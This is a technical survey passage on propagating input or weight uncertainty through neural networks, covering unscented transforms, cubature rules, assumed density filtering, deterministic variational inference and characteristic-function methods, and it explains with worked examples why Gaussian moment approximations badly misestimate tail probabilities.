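Speech recognition was an early application. A recogniser for noisy recordings usually cleans up the sound first, which leaves some uncertainty about the original. *Propagation of uncertainty through multilayer perceptrons for robust automatic speech recognition* (Fernandez Astudillo and da Silva Neto, 2011) carried this uncertainty through the network that scores the possible speech sounds, one layer at a time, assuming independent neurons. Its experiments used ideal ("oracle") information about the uncertainty. *Uncertainty driven Compensation of Multi-Stream MLP Acoustic Models for Robust ASR* (Fernandez Astudillo, Abad and da Silva Neto, 2012) estimated the uncertainty from the noisy recording, and the gains were consistent but smaller. That system approximated the activation function with exponentials and replaced the unscented transform in an earlier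 processing step with a more numerically stable formula.

Abdelaziz, Watanabe and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainty Propagation through Deep Neural Networks*, compared both versions on a network with 440 inputs and seven hidden layers of 2,048 neurons. The task was to recognise sentences mixed with the background noise of a living room. When they treated the neurons as independent, the estimated variances in the second hidden layer were much smaller than those from 10,000 random samples. The table gives the percentage of words the recogniser got wrong, using the mean of the network's final pre-activations as the score:

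| Method | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the uncertainty | 27.59 | 21.67 |
| Unscented, layer by layer | 28.55 | 21.78 |
| Unscented, whole network | 27.80 | 21.35 |
| 50 random samples | 27.27 | 21.27 |

The whole-network version does better than the layered one, but compared with ignoring the uncertainty, it is only slightly better on the test set and is worse on the development set. To save time, Abdelaziz and colleagues used three points instead of the full transform's 881: the mean, and the mean with all 440 inputs shifted up together or down together. These points represent perfectly correlated inputs, although the assumed errors were independent. The recogniser used only the estimated mean, so the error rates don't measure the accuracy of the variance, let alone the tail.

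### Failure regions between the points

The more direct of the two ways to estimate a tail probability from sigma points is to add up the weights of the points whose outputs exceed the threshold. Julier and Uhlmann (2004), in *Unscented Filtering and Nonlinear Estimation*, recommend the transform for functions with jumps because the points can "straddle a discontinuity". Summing the weights works tolerably near the middle of a distribution. For one standard normal input and κ = 2, the points are at −1.73, 0 and 1.73, and the estimated probability of exceeding 1 is 16.7%, against a true value of 15.9%. But the estimate is still 16.7% for a threshold of 1.7, where the true value is 4.5%, and it is zero for any threshold above 1.73.

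Moving the points outwards does not solve this. Each point other than the centre has weight 1/(2(n + κ)) and lies √(n + κ) standard deviations from the mean, so a point with a weight of one in a million is 707 standard deviations away. A Gaussian variable has a one-in-a-million probability of being more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean. Negative weights also make the direct estimate meaningless. If only the centre point of the ten-input example fails, the estimated probability of failure is −233%.

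The other way is to put the estimated mean and variance into the Gaussian tail formula. This adds errors in the moments to the errors of the formula, and the errors in the moments depend on how the failure region lines up with the axes. An example is the network with a narrow steep direction from the previous section, f(x) = x₁ + 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1000|x₃|), whose output exceeds 6 with probability 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Its steep direction is the x₂ axis, and a sigma point lies on that axis. The steep part is active on about one input in 3,000, but the sigma point has a weight of 1/6. As a result, the estimated variance is 2.7 instead of 1.0, and the estimated tail probability is 450 times too high.

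Now rotate the steep direction to halfway between the x₂ and x₃ axes:

f(x) = x₁ + 2 ReLU((x₂ + x₃)/√2 − 1000|x₂ − x₃|/√2).

Rotation doesn't change a standard Gaussian, so the output distribution is the same as before. But the steep part is now zero at every sigma point, so the estimated variance is exactly 1 and the estimated tail probability is a thousand times too low. Rotating L instead of the network would have the same effect.

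Even one input leaves room between the points. For sin(X) with a standard deviation of 3, the transform with κ = 2 estimates a variance of 0.26, which is at least far closer to the true 0.5 than linearisation's 9. Kuang and Lin's counterexample keeps X standard normal, places the points at −a, 0 and a, and uses

Y = sin(πX/a).

The sine is zero at all three points, so the method's estimate of Y is a constant zero. With a = √3, Y's true standard deviation is 0.71, and Y exceeds 0.5 a third of the time. This is aliasing, which also occurs in digital audio, where a wave sampled at points too far apart can produce the same samples as silence.

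In high dimensions the points are also unlike typical inputs, so the network's outputs at these points are a poor guide to how it responds to ordinary noise. For noise on an image with 3,072 pixel values, κ = 0 gives points that change one value by 55 standard deviations and leave the rest untouched. A typical noisy image is about as far from the original, but the change is spread over all the values. With n + κ = 3, a point changes one value by only 1.7 standard deviations, so the image is almost free of noise.

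### Why higher-degree rules do not fix the threshold

Numerical analysts call weighted sums of this kind cubature rules (quadrature in one dimension). *On the relation between Gaussian process quadratures and sigma-point methods* (2015) points out that the unscented transform belongs to a family of rules that McNamee and Stenger had already described. The obvious extension is to make the sum exact for polynomials of higher degree. *A Higher Order Unscented Transform* (2020) reaches degree four, which makes the variance exact for quadratic functions, but its weights can become so large that they amplify small numerical errors.

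A rule that is exact for all polynomials up to degree four needs many points when the network has many inputs. A quadratic polynomial in n variables has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients. With fewer points than that, some nonzero quadratic vanishes at all of them. Its square has degree four and a positive average, but the rule gives an average of zero. The speech network's 440 inputs would therefore need at least 97,461 points. The Gauss–Hermite rule, which uses a grid with p values for each input, is exact up to degree 2p − 1 in each variable but needs pⁿ points. Prüher and colleagues consider it unattractive beyond five dimensions.

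For smooth functions the extra degrees can be worth the cost. A threshold event is different, because the quantity to average jumps from 0 to 1, and polynomials approximate a jump badly. This is already a problem with a single standard normal input and no network at all. The probability of exceeding 4 is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the Gauss–Hermite rule gives:

| Points | Exact up to degree | Estimated probability | Error |
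|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13 | 0 | misses the event |
| 8 | 15 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.6 times too high |
| 9 | 17 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 times too low |
| 10 | 19 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 times too low |
| 11 | 21 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 39 times too low |
| 12 | 23 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 times too high |

Raising the degree from 17 to 21 makes the estimate worse because the estimate depends on which points happen to fall just beyond the threshold. Adding enough points to fix this is easy in one dimension but not in hundreds, where the location of the threshold in input space is also usually unknown.

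Prüher and colleagues propose attaching an error bar to the integral. They model the unknown function as random and widen the estimated covariance to account for its possible values between the points. This gave better-calibrated estimates in a tracking problem where the filter started from wrong initial conditions. But once the settings of the random model are fixed, the size of the error bar depends on where the points lie and not on the function's outputs there, so a network with a narrow failure region between the points gets the same error bar as one without.

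## Assumed density filtering: matching mean and variance neuron by neuron (1999 to 2018)

Linearisation and the unscented transform approximate the mean and variance of a nonlinear function's output. For a single ReLU with a Gaussian input, short formulas give both exactly. Assumed density filtering applies such formulas to every neuron in a layer, treats the outputs as independent Gaussians, and repeats the process at the next layer. It stores only two numbers per neuron, which makes it practical for large image networks.

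### From Bayesian statistics to neural networks

The name comes from a method for learning about an unknown quantity from a stream of observations. After each observation, Bayes' rule gives an updated distribution, which soon becomes too complicated to store. Assumed density filtering replaces it with the closest member of a simple family, usually the Gaussians, and uses that as the prior for the next observation. The closest member is again the one that minimizes the KL divergence, so the new Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the updated distribution. In a neural network, the replacement happens after each layer instead of after each observation.

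The formulas for the mean and variance of a neuron's output have a separate origin. In *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks* (1998; journal version 1999), Frey and Hinton studied networks that generate an image from hidden causes, with Gaussian noise added at every unit. To infer the causes of a given image, they approximated the hidden units' distribution by independent Gaussians and adjusted these to maximise a lower bound on the image's log-probability. The bound depends on each unit only through the mean and variance of its output, so they derived formulas for these in an appendix for several kinds of unit, including rectified ones. Later methods use the same formulas to pass Gaussians forward from layer to layer, which Frey and Hinton did not do.

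In *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2015), Hernández-Lobato and Adams combined the formulas with assumed density filtering to train networks with random weights. For each training example, a forward pass computes a mean and variance for every neuron, and the last pair gives the probability Z of the observed target. A weight with mean m and variance v then gets the new values

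m + v ∂(log Z)/∂m, and v − v²[(∂(log Z)/∂m)² − 2 ∂(log Z)/∂v].

These are the true mean and variance of the weight after the observation if Z is exact. The forward pass approximates Z, so the new variance is occasionally negative, in which case Hernández-Lobato and Adams undo the update.

Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, returned to fixed weights and treated the input as random. They converted existing image networks by replacing each layer with one that takes and returns a mean and a variance for each neuron. This adds no parameters except the size of the input noise.

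### The loop

The calculation has four steps:

1. Describe each input j by a mean μⱼ and a variance vⱼ, and assume that the inputs are independent Gaussians. Gast and Roth use the pixel values as means and a standard deviation of 0.01.
2. For each neuron i in the next layer, compute the pre-activation's mean, Σⱼ wᵢⱼμⱼ + bᵢ, and variance, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²vⱼ.
3. Assume that the pre-activation is Gaussian, and compute the mean and variance of the activation.
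4. Treat the activations as independent Gaussians with these means and variances, and return to step 2.

The variance formula in step 2 is the diagonal approximation, which is exact only if the correlations between neurons are zero or their contributions to the sum cancel.

Step 3 is easy for a ReLU. Let X be normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let α = μ/σ, and let φ and Φ be the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. Then

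E[ReLU(X)] = μΦ(α) + σφ(α),

E[ReLU(X)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α),

and the variance is the second line minus the square of the first. To derive them, write X = μ + σU with U standard normal. The ReLU is on when U > −α, which has probability Φ(α). Over that range, uφ(u) integrates to φ(α) and u²φ(u) to Φ(α) − αφ(α). Expanding μ + σU and its square gives the two lines. (The variance formula printed by Gast and Roth has μ where μ² belongs. For μ = −1 and σ = 1, it would give a negative variance.)

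Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small window of an image, has an exact formula only for two independent Gaussians. If they have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, let θ = √(v₁ + v₂) and α = (μ₁ − μ₂)/θ. The mean of the larger one is then

μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + θφ(α),

and there is a similar formula for the variance. For bigger windows, Gast and Roth take the maximum of a pair, treat it as Gaussian, compare it with the next, and so on. For four independent standard normal values this works well in the middle of the distribution: the estimated mean is 1.030 instead of 1.029, and the standard deviation is 3% too small. The maximum exceeds 4 with probability 0.013%, however, and the Gaussian tail formula gives a value 19 times lower. If the four values are identical, as they nearly are when the same noise affects a whole window, their maximum has mean 0 and the method still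 returns 1.03.

### One neuron in full

Take a single ReLU whose input X is normal with mean −1 and variance 1, and ask how often its output exceeds 2. That happens exactly when X exceeds 2, three standard deviations above its mean, so the answer is 0.00135. The table compares the methods introduced so far:

| Method | Mean | Variance | Estimated P(output > 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearisation at the mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
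| Unscented transform, n + κ = 3 | 0.122 | 0.074 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Exact moments | 0.083 | 0.068 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| First-order reliability method | not needed | not needed | 0.00135 |

At X = −1 the ReLU's output and slope are both zero, so linearisation gives zero variance. The unscented transform places points at −2.73, −1 and 0.73. Only the last gives a nonzero output, and its weight is 1/6, so the estimated mean is 0.73/6 = 0.122. The exact moments use Φ(−1) = 0.1587 and φ(−1) = 0.2420. The mean is −0.1587 + 0.2420 = 0.083, and the second moment is 2 × 0.1587 − 0.2420 = 0.075, so the variance is 0.068.

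The exact moments put the threshold 7.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the resulting probability is ten billion times too low. The unscented transform's moments are less accurate, but its estimate is slightly better because it happens to overestimate both the mean and the variance. Both estimates are far off because the true distribution is not close to Gaussian. The output is exactly zero 84% of the time and otherwise follows the upper tail of X. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance is negative 37% of the time, although a ReLU output is never negative, and its upper tail is far too thin. The reliability method works here because it finds the nearest failing input, X = 2, and returns Q(3) without having to describe the output distribution.

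Fortunately, the shape of one activation matters little inside a network, because the Gaussian assumption applies to the next pre-activation. The central limit theorem makes that plausible if many weakly dependent activations contribute to it. How many does it take? Suppose the next neuron averages independent copies of the ReLU above, and the threshold lies four standard deviations above the average's mean. The Gaussian tail formula with exact moments gives 0.0032% in every row:

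| Neurons averaged | True probability | Formula too low by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 520-fold |
| 100 | 0.042% | 13-fold |
| 10,000 | 0.0048% | 1.5-fold |

With a hundred neurons, the approximation looks reasonable in the middle of the distribution but is still off by a factor of 13 at four standard deviations. Equal positive weights are a hard case because every neuron is skewed in the same direction. With weights of both signs, much of the skewness cancels.

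### The price of dropping correlations

The neurons in a real layer all receive the same inputs, so they are rarely independent. Kuang and Lin give an extreme case in which m hidden neurons each hold a copy of the same standard normal variable and the output is their average. The output equals that variable, so its variance is 1, but the diagonal approximation gives 1/m. With 100 neurons, a threshold three standard deviations from the mean therefore appears to be 30 standard deviations away. Gast and Roth use the same rule for average pooling, where they divide the mean variance in a window by the number of values in it.

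Much weaker correlations also do damage. If m neurons have variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance

(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m.

For 100 neurons and a correlation of 0.05, the variance is 0.0595, but the diagonal approximation gives 0.01, so the estimated standard deviation is 2.4 times too small. The approximation places an event at three standard deviations, with a true probability of 0.00135, at 7.3 standard deviations and gives it a probability of about 10⁻¹³. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to see on a scatter plot of two of these neurons, but the layer has 4,950 pairs, which together contribute about five times as much to the variance as the individual neurons do.

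Widening the layer makes this worse. With 1,000 neurons and the same correlation, the three-sigma event appears to lie beyond 21 standard deviations. However wide the layer is, the true variance of the average never falls below 0.05, the value for 20 independent neurons. The correlation also weakens the case for a Gaussian. If it comes from a component that all the neurons share, the average takes on that component's distribution, which need not be Gaussian.

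The diagonal approximation can instead overestimate the variance when weights have opposite signs. Suppose two class scores each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Their difference also has variance 1, but the approximation gives 2. Its estimate of the probability of a four-sigma change in the difference is then about 70 times too high.

If the weights are random with mean zero, and independent of one another and of the activations, the expected product of two different weights is zero, so the two kinds of error cancel on average. Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018), in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, argue that ignoring correlations is plausible at initialisation, when the weight vectors of different neurons are nearly orthogonal. They tested this in untrained versions of LeNet, a small digit classifier, by estimating how much its activations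 vary across the dataset. At the last layer, the estimated standard deviation was between 0.75 and 1.49 times the true one, depending on the activation function and the initialisation.

Trained networks with noisy inputs did much worse. Shekhovtsov and colleagues compared the estimates with 1,000 random samples, layer by layer, in LeNet and in a deeper network for CIFAR-10 photographs. They also tried dropout, which switches neurons off at random in each layer. These are the ratios just before the softmax, the function that turns scores into class probabilities:

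| Network and source of randomness | Estimated ÷ true standard deviation | Where a four-sigma threshold appears to lie |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, dropout | 0.95 | 4.2 |
| LeNet, input noise with variance 0.01 | 0.69 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 network, dropout | 0.69 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 network, input noise with variance 0.01 | 0.07 | 57 |
| The same with logistic activations | 0.01 | 400 |

If the output is Gaussian, even the ratio of 0.69 makes the estimated probability beyond four standard deviations over 9,000 times too low. In the CIFAR-10 network with noisy inputs and leaky ReLUs, the ratio was 1.00 after the first convolution, 0.59 after the second and 0.26 about halfway through. Shekhovtsov and colleagues attribute this to the convolutions. Neighbouring outputs of a convolution share noise because they come from overlapping patches of the image, but the method ignores this when the next convolution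 adds them up. This agrees with the severe underestimates that the diagonal methods gave for the Iris networks.

The diagonal approximation is less harmful with dropout because each layer adds new randomness that is independent between neurons and outweighs the randomness from earlier layers. Random weights also add new randomness at every layer, so the approximation may be less harmful in Bayesian networks.

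The method did improve the estimates of the mean. In LeNet with an input noise variance of 0.1, an ordinary forward pass on the clean image missed the average output by 1.6 standard deviations, and propagating mean and variance cut this error to 0.1. In the CIFAR-10 network with leaky ReLUs, the error fell only from 2.6 to 1.4, which is large enough by itself to make a tail estimate badly wrong.

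Shekhovtsov and colleagues concede that the accuracy may be insufficient for input noise in deep networks, and hope that calibration will fix it. Calibration could realistically correct the standard deviation, since 5,000 random samples determine it to within about 1% if the output is roughly Gaussian. But the standard deviation would then come from sampling, and the shape of the tail would still be an assumption.

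### What the original papers measured

None of these papers compared an estimated tail probability with the true one, and their goals did not require it. Frey and Hinton reported bounds on the log-probability of images and error rates on handwritten digits. On the digits, a network with one hidden layer performed about as well as factor analysis, a linear method, while using half as many hidden units on average. They found this interesting because factor analysis uses exact covariances between its hidden units, whereas their network assumed independent Gaussians.

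Hernández-Lobato and Adams tested their method on ten regression datasets, mostly with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons. It had lower prediction error than both standard training and an earlier Bayesian method on six of the ten. They also reported the average log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the density that the model assigned to each held-out answer. This measure penalizes thin tails only if some held-out answers fall in them. The Boston housing data, for instance, have only about 50 test cases per split, so a one-in-a-million event will almost certainly not appear. The predicted variance also includes a noise term fitted to the data, which can make up for a network variance that is too small.

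Two of their other experiments test the variance more directly. In the first, the model learned next from the data points with the highest predicted variance. On yacht hydrodynamics data, this reduced the final error to 4.1, compared with 5.4 when points were chosen at random. This result depends only on the order of the variances, so it would be the same if all of them were ten times too small. The second experiment came closest to testing the tails. For a toy problem with 20 data points, it compared plotted bands of three standard deviations around the predictions with those from a long, accurate sampling run. The bands looked similar, but a band drawn from a standard deviation does not show how much probability lies outside it.

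Gast and Roth worked on a much larger scale. Their main task was optical flow, estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames. On a standard synthetic test set, the converted network had an average log-likelihood of −3.3, compared with −6.2 for a version that used dropout and 30 random samples. It processed 38 frames per second, while the dropout version processed 3 and the original network 106. Its predicted uncertainty was also high where the errors were large.

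These are good results for an error bar, but they do not test whether the propagated variance is the variance of the network's output under input noise. Gast and Roth trained the weights through the moment formulas, so training could fit the output variance to the prediction errors even if it did not match the variance caused by the noise. They also added 0.0001 to every variance in every layer for numerical reasons, an amount equal to the variance of the input noise. For optical flow, they gave the output a Laplace-type distribution to match the usual training loss. The choice of distribution greatly affects tail probabilities. An ordinary one-dimensional Laplace variable lies more than four standard deviations above its mean with probability 0.17%, 55 times the Gaussian figure.

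In their experiments with adversarial examples, the robustness came from a new output layer based on the Dirichlet distribution rather than from the propagation. Under the weakest attack, the CIFAR-10 classifier that combined the two kept an accuracy of 56%, compared with 47% for the standard network. The new output layer without propagation reached 66%, while propagation with a conventional output layer reached only about 20%.

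### A use that does not need the tail

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller, such as one for a simulated walking robot, on recorded data without letting it try anything out. A network called the critic estimates the future reward of each action. The danger is that the controller exploits the critic's mistakes in situations the data do not cover, so many methods subtract a penalty where the outcome is uncertain. Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute this penalty by moment matching. A learned model predicts the next state as a Gaussian, and their algorithm, MOMBO, passes its mean and variance through the critic with the ReLU formulas and the diagonal approximation. The training target is

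reward + γ × (mean − β × standard deviation),

where γ discounts future rewards and β sets the degree of caution.

On twelve standard tasks, MOMBO's average final score was 79.5, against 79.8 for MOBILE, a similar method that estimates the variance from ten random samples. MOMBO learned faster, averaging 70.5 over the whole of training compared with MOBILE's 67.7. Akgül and colleagues attribute this to the absence of sampling noise in the penalty. They considered propagating full covariances but decided the benefit would not justify the computation.

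They are probably right for this purpose. The formula uses a standard deviation rather than a tail probability, the critics are shallow, and β is a setting the user can tune. If the diagonal approximation makes every standard deviation half as large as it should be, doubling β removes the error. The penalty also does not have to be a reliable bound. It was at least as large as the critic's actual error in only 16% to 74% of cases, depending on the task, yet this rate was still the best of the three methods compared on nine of the twelve tasks. Akgül and colleagues list the assumption of normally distributed values as a limitation and suggest heavier-tailed distributions as a possible improvement.

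## Deterministic variational inference and the tails of Bayesian networks (2019 to 2026)

Most of the methods so far fix the weights and treat the input as random. A Bayesian neural network instead takes one particular input and treats the weights as random, because many settings of them are plausible given the training data. A tail probability might then be the chance that a given driver makes an insurance claim above 80,000 euros.

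Bayes' rule defines the distribution of the weights given the data, called the posterior, but nobody can compute it for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution q, usually one in which every weight is an independent Gaussian with its own mean and variance. Training adjusts these means and variances to maximise

(average over q of the log-likelihood of the data) − (KL divergence of q from the prior).

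The second term can be computed from a formula. The first is an average over all the weights. Most software estimates this average by drawing random weights at every training step, which makes the gradients noisy. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wu, Nowozin and colleagues, 2018) computes the average by moment propagation instead.

### A layer with random weights

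Let activations hⱼ enter a layer whose weights wᵢⱼ have means mᵢⱼ and variances vᵢⱼ. Assume that the weights are independent of one another and of the activations. The pre-activation of neuron i then has

mean = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ E[hⱼ] + E[bᵢ],

variance = Σⱼ Σₗ mᵢⱼ mᵢₗ Cov(hⱼ, hₗ) + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ E[hⱼ²] + Var(bᵢ).

The first term of the variance is the usual linear formula with the mean weights in place of fixed ones. The second comes from the randomness of the weights and is absent from the covariance of two different neurons, because they share inputs but not weights. The input to the first layer is fixed, so that layer's pre-activations are independent and exactly Gaussian.

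The mean and variance after a ReLU follow from the formulas in the previous section. The covariance of two ReLUs is harder. If their inputs have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, correlation ρ, and means of α₁ and α₂ standard deviations, the approximation is

Cov(h₁, h₂) ≈ σ₁σ₂ [ρ Φ(α₁)Φ(α₂) + correction].

The first term is exact in the limit where either neuron is almost always on or almost always off. The correction is a bell-shaped function of α₁ and α₂, fitted to the exact value and curvature at α₁ = α₂ = 0. The method then treats the next layer's pre-activations as Gaussian.

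For regression the network has two outputs, a prediction m and the logarithm ℓ of the noise variance. If these are jointly Gaussian with means m̄ and ℓ̄, variances Vₘ and Vₗ, and covariance C, the expected log-likelihood of an observation y is

−½ [log 2π + ℓ̄ + (Vₘ + (m̄ − C − y)²) exp(Vₗ/2 − ℓ̄)].

Training can differentiate this without sampling. To make predictions, the method adds a second Gaussian assumption, treating y itself as normal with mean m̄ and variance Vₘ + exp(ℓ̄ + Vₗ/2). This makes the tail too thin even if m and ℓ are Gaussian, because uncertainty in the variance gives y heavier tails than a normal variable with the same overall variance. For example, if Vₘ is zero and ℓ has a standard deviation of 0.5, y lies more than four standard deviations above its mean 15 times as often as the Gaussian tail formula predicts.

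The computation grows with the cube of the layer's width and takes about as long as drawing 300 samples. A version with the diagonal approximation takes about as long as a single sample. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues compared both with sampling-based training (ten samples per step) on nine regression datasets. The full method had the higher test log-likelihood on seven, tied on one and was slightly behind on the ninth. Its largest lead was 0.35 nats per data point. (A nat is a unit of log-likelihood, and a lead of one nat means a density e, or 2.7, times higher.)

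The diagonal version did almost as well, which the paper calls surprising. The architecture explains much of this, because the networks had one hidden layer and independent weights, which make the hidden neurons independent at any given input. The diagonal approximation therefore ignores only the covariance between m and ℓ at the output layer.

### When are the sums Gaussian?

From the second layer on, each pre-activation is a sum of products of random weights and random activations. Such products have heavy tails. For example, the product of two independent standard normal variables has variance 1 but exceeds 4 with probability 0.32%, a hundred times the Gaussian probability. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues use the central limit theorem to justify a Gaussian approximation, but even for a sum of 50 independent products of standard normals, the Gaussian formula underestimates the tail probability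 at four standard deviations by a factor of 2.3.

They checked the argument on a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on 500 points of synthetic data. At one input, they compared the estimated distributions of m and ℓ with 20,000 random samples, before and after training. The curves agreed very well by eye, as they did in networks with five layers of 125 or 25 neurons, though not with five layers of 5. This comparison tests the middle of the distribution but not the far tail, because if the output were Gaussian, 20,000 samples would contain on average less than one value more than four standard deviations above the mean.

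Theory suggests that the far tail is never Gaussian in a network of finite width with more than one random layer. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (2018) proves that if the weights have independent Gaussian priors, a neuron in layer k has a sub-Weibull tail, and *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) gives its tail parameter as k/2. The logarithm of the tail probability at threshold t therefore falls like −t^(2/k) instead of −t². A rough argument gives the same exponent. A neuron in layer k depends on products of k Gaussian weights. The most likely way for such a product to reach t is for every factor to be about t^(1/k), and each factor has a probability of roughly exp(−t^(2/k)/2) of being that large. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, sharpen the result and confirm that the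 tails become heavier with depth.

The theorems cover untrained networks, but the rough argument also applies to a trained q with independent Gaussian weights. If the weights are fixed and the input is Gaussian, a ReLU network's far tail always has a Gaussian exponent, so a Gaussian approximation can get only the tail's scale wrong. These results don't determine where the heavy tail begins, and in a wide layer it may begin only at probabilities well below one in a million.

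### Good scores from wrong variances

A high test log-likelihood does not show that the propagated distributions are correct, because training can adjust the weights to compensate for a biased formula. Kuang and Lin illustrate this with a model that outputs aZ, where Z is standard normal and a is a parameter. The true variance is a². Suppose the propagation formula gives 2a, and the data have variance 1. Training will then set a = 1/2, and the predicted variance will match the data. But the model's actual standard deviation is 1/2, so an event that the formula places at three standard deviations is actually at six.

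As in Hernández-Lobato and Adams's method, the fitted noise variance can also compensate for a network variance that is too small. The predictive variance is again too small in regions without data, because the variance due to the weights should grow there but the noise variance need not.

For two ReLUs whose inputs have correlation 0.5, Wright and colleagues put the largest error of the covariance formula in deterministic variational inference at 0.116, against 0.0004 for their own power series. When they trained networks with each, the average test log-likelihoods differed by at most 0.03 on eight of nine datasets. These networks had a single hidden layer and independent weights, so their hidden neurons were uncorrelated and a better formula for correlated neurons could hardly have helped.

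The figure of 0.116 probably reflects a misprint. Omitting the correction would cause an error of at most 0.020. At zero means and a correlation of 0.5, the correction printed in the 2018 paper adds 0.126 to the covariance, but the exact value is 0.020.

Better evidence comes from Thompson, St-Onge and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions*. They trained networks with two random hidden layers, where correlations do arise, on eight regression datasets. The diagonal version of deterministic variational inference had a better average test log-likelihood than the full version on all eight. Most of the differences were small, but one was 0.24 nats. The diagonal version ignores these correlations, so it should have scored worse if the scores measured the accuracy of propagation.

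To test propagation alone, Kuang and Lin train the network by sampling, freeze q, and compare each method's mean and variance with those from a million random draws of the weights. On this test, more accurate formulas gave more accurate results, and exact moment matching came closest. The comparison covers only the first two moments, so it does not test accuracy in the tail.

In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) propagate variances through transformers and convolutional networks using the diagonal approximation. They acknowledge that its errors compound with depth, and compensate explicitly by multiplying the variance at key layers by factors fitted to held-out data. On a visual reasoning task, the model could then answer 14.6% of the questions at an error rate of 0.5%, compared with 8.2% of them with an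 earlier propagation method. This is useful for deciding when a model should decline to answer. Like any calibration on typical data, it is limited for estimating tail probabilities, because each factor is the same for every input and the distributions remain Gaussian.

### CF-Prop: the whole distribution through one layer

Thompson and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption with a method called CF-Prop. It propagates the characteristic function, φ(t) = E[exp(itX)], rather than moments. This function is the Fourier transform of the density and determines the distribution. The method is attractive mainly because the characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions.

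The layer has a fixed input x, random weights and biases, ReLU activations and a fixed linear readout, so that the output is η = Σ Vᵤ ReLU(zᵤ) + c, where zᵤ is the pre-activation of neuron u. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Multiply the characteristic functions of the bias and of each weight times its input. This gives φ for the pre-activation z of one neuron.
2. Apply the ReLU. It moves all the probability below zero to a single point at zero and leaves the rest alone. To separate the two halves, CF-Prop uses the Hilbert transform H. Applied to φ, it has the effect of multiplying the density by −i at positive values and by i at negative ones. The combination ½(φ + iH[φ]) therefore keeps only the positive half. Adding the point mass at zero gives

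   φ_ReLU(t) = ½ {1 + φ(t) + i(H[φ](t) − H[φ](0))}.

3. Replace t by Vᵤt for each neuron, multiply the results together, and multiply by exp(itc) for the constant.
4. Invert the Fourier transform to recover the density of η.

For Gaussian weights the second step has a closed form, so only the inversion must be computed numerically. The use of the Hilbert transform to handle a ReLU comes from *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (2022), which studies networks with fixed weights and a random input.

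Training often needs no inversion. If the data follow a gamma distribution with mean exp(η), for instance, the expected log-likelihood depends only on the averages of η and exp(−η). The second average is φ evaluated at t = i. Thompson and colleagues call this training method CF-VI.

### The same networks under each method

Their first experiment isolates the effect of the Gaussian assumption. They trained networks on a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings. Each network had one fixed and one random hidden layer of the same width, which ranged from 8 to 256 neurons across the experiment. They trained 20 networks at each width, then applied CF-Prop, deterministic variational inference and Wright and colleagues' power series to the same trained weights.

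All the methods estimated the mean correctly, but the two moment methods underestimated the tails, while CF-Prop matched random sampling throughout. At 128 neurons, where the approximation had looked excellent in the 2018 check, the total variation distance between deterministic variational inference and sampling averaged 0.017 over the test inputs and reached 0.064 at the worst one. Checking a single input, as in 2018, can therefore make the approximation look more accurate than it is. Many networks have fewer than 128 neurons per layer, including the 50-neuron ones in the 2018 regression tests.

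This test is unusually clean because the neurons in the random layer are independent and their pre-activations are exactly Gaussian. Deterministic variational inference therefore computes the mean and variance of the readout exactly, and the only error comes from approximating the readout's distribution as Gaussian. But a total variation distance of 0.064 allows almost any relative error in a probability of one in a million.

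In the second experiment, Thompson and colleagues trained a network with 32 neurons per layer on 30 noisy points of a sine curve, leaving a gap between −1 and 1. Where there were data, all the methods agreed with 100,000 random samples. Inside the gap, CF-VI still agreed, but the moment methods gave 99% intervals that were too narrow. This is probably because most of the spread near the data comes from the Gaussian noise, while most of the spread in the gap comes from the random weights, whose contribution is not Gaussian. An analyst who checks the approximation only on inputs like the training data would miss this error.

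### Insurance claims

The most striking result concerns the size of French motor insurance claims, which has a very heavy tail. A network with one fixed and one random layer, each of 16 neurons, predicts the logarithm of the average claim from details such as the driver's age and the car's power. A gamma distribution describes the scatter around that average.

For a driver with a poor claims record (a score of 140, where 100 is neutral), deterministic variational inference and random sampling with 1,000 draws both underestimated the probability of a claim above 80,000 euros by a factor of 10⁸. Sampling reached CF-VI's estimate only with 10¹¹ draws. Most of the probability must therefore come from weight settings so rare that 1,000 draws almost always miss them.

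Thompson and colleagues note that a few rarely active neurons often dominate the tail, and a made-up example shows that a single layer can produce an error of that order of magnitude. In the example, most of the layer contributes a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 to η. One more neuron has a normal pre-activation with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. It is active in only 2.3% of weight draws and raises the variance of η by about the same percentage. The probability that η exceeds 4, which would make the average claim 55 times the usual one, is 4 × 10⁻⁸. The Gaussian tail formula with exact moments gives 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is 27 million times too low.

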